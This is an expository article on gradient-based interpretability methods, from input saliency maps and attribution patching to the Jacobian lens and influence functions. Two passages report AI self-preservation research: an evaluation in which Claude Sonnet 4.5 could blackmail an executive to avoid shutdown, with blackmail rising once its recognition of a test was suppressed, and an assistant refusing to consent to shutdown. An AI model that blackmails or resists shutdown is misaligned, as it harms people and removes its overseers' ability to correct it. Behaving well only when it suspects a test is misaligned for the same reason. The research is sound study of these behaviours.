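In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the inputs with the largest derivatives, ignoring signs, are the most useful for the task. They first used a modified version of ROAR, in which they trained one network on images that contained only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that contained only the lowest-ranked ones, then compared their accuracies. For ordinary deep networks on two collections of photographs, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. But on pictures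 of house numbers, a smaller network's gradients ranked the pixels in roughly the right order.

This comparison has the same weaknesses as other retraining tests, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the label is known in advance. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains that part, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images. The trained networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers. A map of what these networks relied on should therefore highlight the digit and not the square.

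The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting every position where a digit could appear, including positions where the given image had none. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

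A small function shows how leakage can arise. Suppose there are five inputs, one of which is 1 or −1 while the others are 0, and the network has to output that number. It can do so by adding all five:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

For the input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the output comes entirely from x₂, but the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The gradient correctly shows that raising any of the five inputs would raise the output, but not which input produced the output in this case. Multiplying the gradient by the input would single out x₂, but only because the other inputs are exactly 0. The square in BlockMNIST isn't blank, so multiplying wouldn't automatically remove it.

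Shah and colleagues proved that, on a simplified version of BlockMNIST, a very wide network with one hidden layer can learn a classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the digit could appear, and zero everywhere else. The gradient therefore doesn't show where the digit is in a particular example, although the gradient of a ReLU network could in principle do so. In an experiment, a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

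Adversarially trained networks did much better. They are trained on images altered slightly in whichever way most increases their loss, so that they learn to withstand such changes. Their gradients highlighted the digit and not the square, and on photographs they ranked useful pixels above useless ones. Shah and colleagues don't know exactly why adversarial training reduces leakage. Adversarial training also produces a different network, so that network's clean maps can't explain an ordinary classifier.

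### The same probabilities with different gradients

Most saliency maps show the gradient of a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a network's predictions don't determine this gradient. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That amount can be any function of the input, and its gradient is then added to every logit's gradient.

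Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, whose logits are 2x₁ and −2x₁. The second input has no effect on anything. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the logits are 1 and −1, so the probability of A is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Here is what happens when someone adds the same function to both logits:

| Added to both logits | Logits of A and B | Probability of A | Gradient of A's logit | Gradient of the gap between the logits |
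| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 and −1 | 0.88 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 10x₂ | 11 and 9 | 0.88 | (2, 10) | (4, 0) |
| −2x₁ | 0 and −2 | 0.88 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |

The three classifiers give the same probabilities as each other on every input. But a gradient map of A's logit would highlight x₁ in the first, mainly x₂ in the second and nothing in the third. Ordinary training does little to prevent such differences, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

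The gradient of the gap between the two logits avoids the problem, as the last column shows. The gradient of A's probability also avoids it, at about (0.42, 0) in all three cases, but it shrinks when the network is confident. With more than two classes, one has to either choose which logit to compare with A's or subtract from the gradient of A's logit the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. The second option gives the gradient of the logarithm of A's probability.

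The same applies to a language model that outputs "apple". Part of the gradient of the "apple" logit may raise the logits of all other tokens equally, and so have no effect on the model's choice. The gradient of the difference between the "apple" and "banana" logits leaves that part out. It helps explain why the model output "apple" rather than "banana", which is more useful to know.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) similarly argues that two rounds of training could produce networks with the same outputs near an input but very different logit gradients. In tests with artificially planted cues, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the scores of gradient-based methods varied considerably depending on whether the methods explained logits or probabilities. Maps based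 on logits located the cue better, so the option with the weaker theoretical justification can still work well on actual networks.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why logit gradients often look sensible even though nothing requires this. A classifier's logits can also be read as a rough measure of how typical an image is of each class. If that measure is accurate, the gradient will show which changes would make a picture of a bird look more like a typical bird, so it will highlight the bird.

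To test this, they trained several networks on small photographs, encouraging some to have accurate measures of typicality and one to have an inaccurate measure. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and recorded the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the networks with more accurate measures did best. They were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the ordinary network could do without. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also exposes a weakness in removal tests, because a map can score well even when it comes from a different network than the one it is meant to explain.

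They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpreting classifiers, or using them only with networks trained in one of these special ways. That training lowered accuracy from 78.0% for the ordinary network to 76.6% and 72.2% for the two networks whose gradients did best.

Networks can give identical answers and still have different heat maps. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that classified digits identically, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were the same, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps because zero stood for a different shade in each encoding. The maps matched when both used a black image as the baseline. People can also deliberately alter a network's maps while barely changing its predictions, so a map from someone with a reason to mislead is weak evidence.

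### What attributions can't show about other inputs

People often use attributions to judge how the output would change if the input were different. For example, someone whose loan application was rejected may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't answer such counterfactual questions reliably. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular relative of the Shapley–Shubik method.

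The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness, the axiom about attributions adding up, and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Many researchers consider both properties advantages.

One input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare these functions:

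f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Since x is the only input, any complete method must give it an attribution of 1 in both cases. But g rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls. If x increases from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g drops to 0.8. An applicant who saw that income had contributed +1 to her score couldn't tell from this whether earning more would raise or lower the score.

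Conversely, two functions that respond identically to changes near the actual input can have attributions with opposite signs. The function h(x) = x + 5 × ReLU(0.5 − x) equals f for all x above 0.5, but h is 2.5 at the baseline, so the attribution to x is −1.5 instead of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by how well a person can tell apart two kinds of model, such as those whose output rises with a feature and those whose output falls. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" 70% of the time will, on average, correctly classify 70% of the rising models and 30% of the falling ones. These two rates add up to 100% however often the person answers "rises". The theorem shows that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total across all the models considered.

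This result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the person is asking about. If someone asks about incomes within £1,000 of the applicant's own, a baseline income of zero meets the second condition. The result also assumes that the possible models include many piecewise linear functions that agree near the actual input and differ elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

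The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so attributions might still work well for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard tabular and image datasets and found that complete and linear methods can also fail on average. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result for much simpler functions that depend on a group of correlated features, and suggests scoring whole groups instead of individual features.

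Some counterfactual questions have reliable answers. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of extremely small changes. Complete and linear methods can get this effect wrong because they also depend on the network's behaviour near the baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature changed. A lender who wants to know whether a higher income would help can enter several higher incomes and compare the scores. This requires only query access, and it can be more reliable than integrated gradients for specific questions like this.

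Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a published study of clinical trials, which took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. An attribution of zero doesn't establish this, because positive and negative effects between the baseline and the actual input can cancel out.

### Finding spurious cues

Repeated queries work best when a person already has something specific to test. A heat map could still be useful if it drew attention to a spurious cue nobody had thought of, such as a watermark that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

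In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and three other researchers trained networks on images with planted cues and confirmed that the networks relied on those cues. They then tested whether heat maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal the cues to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that don't occupy a distinct place in the image, such as a slightly blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network depended on a cue when it didn't.

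*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by Adebayo and a partly different group, was somewhat more favourable. It found that the methods could reveal that a network relied on the background of a photograph. But when people were asked to judge whether networks were defective, they relied mainly on the networks' predictions and failed to identify the defective ones from the maps.

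If a heat map highlights a watermark, a radiologist has good reason to cover the watermark and run the network again. The network may still depend on a watermark that the map doesn't highlight, and the radiologist can only find out by doing the same experiment.

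## What do gradients reveal about the computation inside a network?

Covering a watermark in an image and rerunning the network shows whether the output depends on the watermark. Someone with the weights can do the same kind of experiment inside the network by overwriting an activation instead of pixels. A large model has too many activations to overwrite one at a time, so researchers use activation gradients to guess which ones are worth overwriting.

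### Copying a value from one run into another

Activation patching compares two prompts. In an example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first prompt names the city Barcelona and stops just before the country, and the second does the same with Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations. They then rerun the Barcelona prompt, but replace one activation with its value from the Beijing run and let the later layers recompute. If the probability of "Spain" falls sharply, that activation carried information about the city that the model was using.

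The result of patching depends on the second prompt, much as an integrated gradient depends on its baseline. Both prompts ask for a country, so a component that detects this request has about the same activation in both runs. Patching it barely changes the output, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

Each patch takes a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token.

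Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from one gradient. Call the activation a in the first run and a′ in the second, and let M be the measure of the output, such as the log probability of "Spain". Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Close to a, the measure changes at the rate given by its gradient, so

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

If the activation is a list of numbers, one multiplies the change in each number by the corresponding derivative and adds the products. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the derivatives for every component in the model. The method therefore needs three passes instead of billions, but it treats everything after the patched component as linear.

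Attribution patching's approximation can fail when a patch crosses a kink, as with changes to an input. In the network y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), copying the sum inside the ReLU from the run on (1, 3) into the run on (1, 1) lowers the output by 3, but attribution patching estimates a fall of 6.

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then patch them in that order to measure their actual effects. This reveals any components whose effects were overestimated. Badly underestimated components are a bigger problem, because they may rank too low to ever be patched. On language models with up to 12 billion weights, this procedure found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components together.

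### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Underrated components often feed into attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, then passes the scores through softmax to set how much it takes from each. With only two positions, the first position's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the first score minus the second.

If the gap is 10 in the first run and −2 in the second, the share falls from 0.99995 to 0.12, so the head switches almost entirely to the other position. But the slope of the curve at a gap of 10 is only about 0.000045, because saturation also occurs here, in the middle of the network. Multiplying that slope by the change of −12 in the gap gives an estimated change in the share of −0.0005, when the real change is −0.88.

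Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. In the example, they would calculate the new share of 0.12 and multiply the change of −0.88 by the derivative of the output measure with respect to the share. Doing this for every head takes less computation than two more forward passes.

Cancelling effects need a different fix. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −9.9 and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

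To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. They then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the indirect effect of −9.9 runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10. In a model with 24 layers, the average comes to about 0.5. This is half the true effect but five times the original estimate, and it might rank the component high enough for someone to check it.

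The two repairs together make up AtP\*. The attention repair accounted for most of the improvement on attention components. The other repair helped with a few neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated, but it mattered less when the researchers averaged over many pairs of prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. AtP\* can still miss components that matter, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the low-ranked components and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still hidden among them.

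In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov (2024) adapted integrated gradients to edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's input. The basic estimate of an edge's effect is the change in the sender's output between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. They averaged that gradient over several points between the two prompts' embeddings, so that a near-zero gradient at one end couldn't hide the effect. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits found with a single gradient, even when the two kinds had many edges in common.

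### Measuring the errors

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with true patching on 14 combinations of model and task. Across these combinations, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Another is to complete a factual statement. The table gives some of the results, along with the effect of three corrections:

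| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature correction, one step | Curvature correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Too slow |

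The curvature correction is Zhang and Wang's own. A gradient assumes that the output measure follows a straight line as the activation changes, and the correction adds the next term, which describes how the line bends:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ gδ + ½Hδ²

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If M were a² and a rose from 1 to 3, M would change by 8. The gradient term alone gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the curvature term adds the other 4. Software computes the curvature term by differentiating the gradient, which takes one more backward pass for each component. The five-step version splits the change in the activation into five parts and recalculates both terms at the start of each.

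The Pythia row shows that corrections of this kind can increase the error. A single step more than doubled it, because the activation changed so much that the curvature at the starting point was a poor guide to the rest of the path. The facts rows are more discouraging, because even the better corrections left errors of 40% or more.

The integrated gradients in the table move one head's activation at a time, unlike Hanna and colleagues' method, which moves the whole prompt. Moving one head at a time is also much slower, taking about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task with a model of eight billion weights.

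Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They argue that AtP\* is incomplete because it handles only local curvature. However, they left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works on smaller components, so the comparison doesn't show how much this limitation matters.

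Large errors in the estimated size of effects don't always make the ranking unreliable. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching picked out 19 of the 20 most important heads. But it underestimated the effect of one head that responds to repeated names by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its true effect was the seventh largest. A researcher who patched only the top 20 by estimate would have missed this head. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

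A few real patches can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors for many components have the same sign. They patched 256 neurons per layer, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest because they had the largest estimates. They then added the sample's median error to every estimate they hadn't checked. In a model with 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

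The sample had to be representative. Using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks. A similar problem affected a version of the method that learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. This version cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task. The earlier measurements came mostly from cases where a head's estimate was large, and those cases may not have been typical.

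Even perfect estimates would only locate the components that matter. They measure each component's effect on its own, so they don't show how well a group of components works together. A list of 20 important heads also doesn't show what information the heads pass to each other.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025 by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for tracing those connections. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt in which the nodes are features and the number on each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

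The researchers first replace the layers that process each position separately. They train the substitute, called a transcoder, to produce similar outputs from a small number of active features. People can then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

The researchers next make the influence between features linear. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions. The vectors depend linearly on what earlier features wrote, but the weights come from softmax, which is nonlinear, so the researchers hold the weights fixed. If a head takes 80% of its output from the word "Dallas" and 20% from another word, and those percentages stay fixed, doubling what a feature wrote at "Dallas" doubles that feature's contribution to the head's output. The researchers also fix the number that each normalisation step divides by, as Golden does in his linear maps. The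 only remaining nonlinearity is inside the features, and each edge ends at a feature's input, before that nonlinearity applies.

A feature's input is then exactly the sum of each earlier feature's activation times a fixed derivative. One backward pass from the receiving feature gives all of these derivatives. Activation times gradient was only an approximation in attribution patching, but it is exact here because the researchers removed the parts of the model that made it inexact.

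One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas. These combine with features for the idea of a capital to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

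That experiment is necessary because the graph describes an altered model, in which attention patterns are fixed. In the real model, changing a feature also changes the attention patterns. The graph therefore can't show why a head attended to "Dallas", which may be the main thing to explain for some behaviours.

The transcoder also misses part of what the original layers compute. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers add correction terms to make each graph's totals correct, but nobody knows what those terms represent. Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

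### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph takes a lot of work to read and applies to one prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler method called the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to turn activations into words (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a logit for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model. Closer to the beginning, the numbers don't yet mean what they would after the last layer, so the resulting words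 are mostly nonsense.

The Jacobian lens first translates the early list into the form it would have at the end. Write h for the residual stream at layer l and position t. A small change to h alters the final residual stream at that position and at all later ones, and the Jacobian gives the rates. Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training data. This produces one matrix, J_l, for each layer l. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_l, apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, and list the highest-scoring tokens. These are the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

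The Jacobian for one prompt reflects both a general tendency and the circumstances of that prompt, and averaging over many prompts helps isolate the tendency. Suppose that increasing an activation in a certain direction changes the logit for "spider" by 7, −2, −4 and 7 in four prompts. Any one of these figures would be misleading, but their average of 2 suggests that the increase tends to raise the logit slightly across contexts. With 1,000 independent prompts, the random variation in the average would be about 32 times smaller than in a single prompt.

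Unlike Golden's maps, the average matrix isn't exact for any particular prompt. Opposite effects in different contexts can also cancel when averaged, as they can between the noisy copies in SmoothGrad, so the lens may miss a direction that strongly affects a word's logit.

Another predecessor, the tuned lens, also has a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this tends to skip the intermediate steps, since the training rewards the final answer. In their experience, the ordinary logit lens is still quite useful, and the Jacobian lens improves on it mainly in earlier layers.

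When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list at successively later layers, although the model writes only 49. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the model or the method.

### Swapping one word for another

A word in the readout might be a by-product that later layers ignore. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by editing activations. The lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, so they measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts, and let the model continue with the rest of the activation unchanged.

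Their main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words worked best about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model was still using "spider" to work out the number. This is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

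The success rate was lower in a test of whether different tasks use the same representation. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the same swap of "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps worked most reliably for countries. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap.

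Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens identifies the part of the activation that affects the model's answer. For 90 prompts, they estimated the direction of the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 of the lens's word directions, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the word-direction part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the edit from altering the word directions in later layers. This suggests that the lens identifies a small part of the activation with an unusually large effect on this kind of reasoning.

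A test with passages in Spanish and other languages shows why the swaps are needed as well as the readouts. The name of the passage's language appeared in the readout about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks on nearly every trial, but it had little effect on the other two, and the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The gradients suggested that "Spanish" might be involved in all four tasks, but only the swaps showed that the model depended on it for two.

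The same procedure can test a suspected reason for a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 invented emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout, which suggested that the model might be behaving well because it had recognised a test. When they removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its behaviour.

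### What is represented and how the model computes it

The obvious objection to the Jacobian lens is that it finds concepts without explaining the computation that uses them. The readout for the spider prompt doesn't show how the model got from "the animal that spins webs" to "spider", or how later layers got from "spider" to 8. The swap shows that the second step depends on the first, but explains neither. An attribution graph at least gives a possible path from one to the other.

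Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. The lens treats an activation as a collection of separate words, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which of them belong together or how. It also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Swapping number words often failed, perhaps because the model does small sums in another part of the activation or because its representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's name.

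Another reason for caution is that Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, whose weights outsiders don't have, so other researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude to check the success rates. They can test the method on other models, because Anthropic has released code for it and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a demonstration on models with public weights.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lucy Farnik and colleagues used Jacobians to study computation more directly. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations with a few active features at a time, but each feature may still depend on many features in the layer before. They trained one autoencoder on a layer's input and another on its output, and penalised large derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. Most of these derivatives were close to zero after training,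 so each output feature depended mainly on a few input features. The autoencoders preserved the model's performance about as well as ordinary ones.

They found fewer strong connections in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that training, and not just the penalty, produced some of this structure. The layers were also close to linear when described with these features, so the derivatives were a reasonable guide to the effects of larger changes. This might not hold for every feature, though. A feature can have a large effect even when its derivative is near zero, as in saturated attention, and switching the feature off and running the model again tests for this.

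## What do gradients with respect to the weights reveal about training?

Input and activation gradients describe a network with fixed weights. Training changes the weights, using the weight gradient of the loss on a chosen set of examples. Changing every weight in proportion to its derivative, but in the opposite direction, reduces the loss on those examples faster than any other equally small change.

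### One training step

Suppose the network y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) outputs 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but the correct output is 4. The derivatives of the loss (y − 4)² with respect to the weights 2, −1 and 3 are −6, −6 and −2. With a step size of 0.01, subtracting 0.01 times each derivative from its weight changes the weights to 2.06, −0.94 and 3.02, which raises the output to 3.38.

The same training step has a different effect on the equivalent network y = 1.5 × ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂), because its weight gradients are different:

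| Input | Output of both before the step | First network after | Second network after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3.38 | 3.17 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 9.60 | 9.38 |
| (1, 2.1) | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |

The derivatives don't show what each weight does. The first two are equal, although one weight makes the output rise with x₁ and the other makes it fall with x₂. The derivatives also don't show what else the step will change. The developer trained only on (1, 1), but the first network now gives a positive output at (1, 2.1) too. Nobody could have predicted from outputs alone that this would happen in one network and not the other.

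A developer with the weights can estimate the side effect on any particular example. If g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, and η is the step size, the step changes the weights by −η g(z). The loss on another example q then changes by about

−η × g(q) · g(z)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the product is positive, training on z also lowers the loss on q. This takes only one more backward pass, but the developer has to think of q first.

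### Influence functions

The same idea can help explain a model's behaviour after training. Someone might want to know how an output would have differed if the training data had contained an extra copy of some document, or had left it out. Retraining a large model for every document is impossible in practice. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the answer from gradients. If f is a number computed from the model, such as the log probability of an output, then adding a copy of z to N training examples changes f by about

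−(1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of trained weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f is the gradient of f. The Hessian, H, is the matrix describing the curvature of the average training loss. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, one more example can't move the weights far that way, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this by dividing the example's gradient by the curvature. Reversing the sign of the formula gives the estimated effect of removing the example.

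Suppose a model predicts y as θx, where θ is its only weight. Fitting it to 100 training examples gives θ = 2, and the average of x² over those examples is 4. With a loss of ½(θx − y)², the curvature, H, equals that average. For a new example with x = 3 and y = 9, the model predicts 6, so the gradient of the loss is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. The formula gives a change in θ of −(1/100) × (1/4) × (−9) = 0.0225. Refitting the model with the new example included gives a change of 0.0220, which raises the prediction at x = 10 by about 0.22. If the average of x² had been 16, the same example would have moved θ only a quarter as far.

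The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, nevertheless applied the method to a language model of that size. The largest earlier application had been to a network of 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues ignored interactions between layers and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces about a trillion entries with about two million. They also left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the training data.

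One output in the study was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, in which it said it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages mainly shared words with this reply, such as a news article about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in the desert. The most influential passages for larger models therefore seemed to share themes with the reply, even when the wording was different.

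Grosse and colleagues also tested whether typical replies were copied from a few passages. When a model completed a famous quotation, the search returned passages containing it, so the method could detect clear cases of memorisation. For typical replies, the influence was spread over many passages. For each of the eight outputs they plotted, adding another copy of any single passage would have multiplied the output's estimated probability by less than e (about 2.7).

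In another experiment, they invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Training passages that gave the office before the name had a strong estimated influence on the model's ability to complete it. Passages that gave the name first had much less, and removing the office from them did not change their estimated influence. The model was apparently learning the name from these passages, but not its connection to the office.

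These results don't fully explain the assistant's refusal, because the assistant was a larger, fine-tuned model, and Grosse and colleagues calculated influences in smaller models that had only been pretrained on text. The passages help explain how a model could produce such a reply before fine-tuning reinforced or suppressed it, but not why the assistant gave it.

### Comparisons with retraining

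Influence functions are accurate for simple models such as the one-weight example, whose loss has a single lowest point. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested them on networks by removing training examples, continuing training from the trained weights and comparing the real effects with the estimates. For a small network that classified flowers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but 0.51 without it. Increasing the width of a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a standard 50-layer network trained on 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15.

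The last figure may be partly due to a problem with the comparison. When Basu and colleagues trained that network a little longer on all the photographs, its loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million photographs.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the disagreement between influence functions and retraining to five causes. Influence functions describe small movements around the existing solution, whereas retraining from the original starting weights can lead to a different one. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. A third cause is damping, a small constant that researchers add to the curvature because a deep network's loss is flat in some directions,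 where the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones. The other two causes, the linear approximation and errors in inverting the curvature, mattered much less.

They then compared the estimates with a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained weights and raises the loss on the example being removed, while penalising changes to the weights and to the network's predictions on the training data. These are the correlations with the estimates for three networks trained on handwritten digits:

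| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
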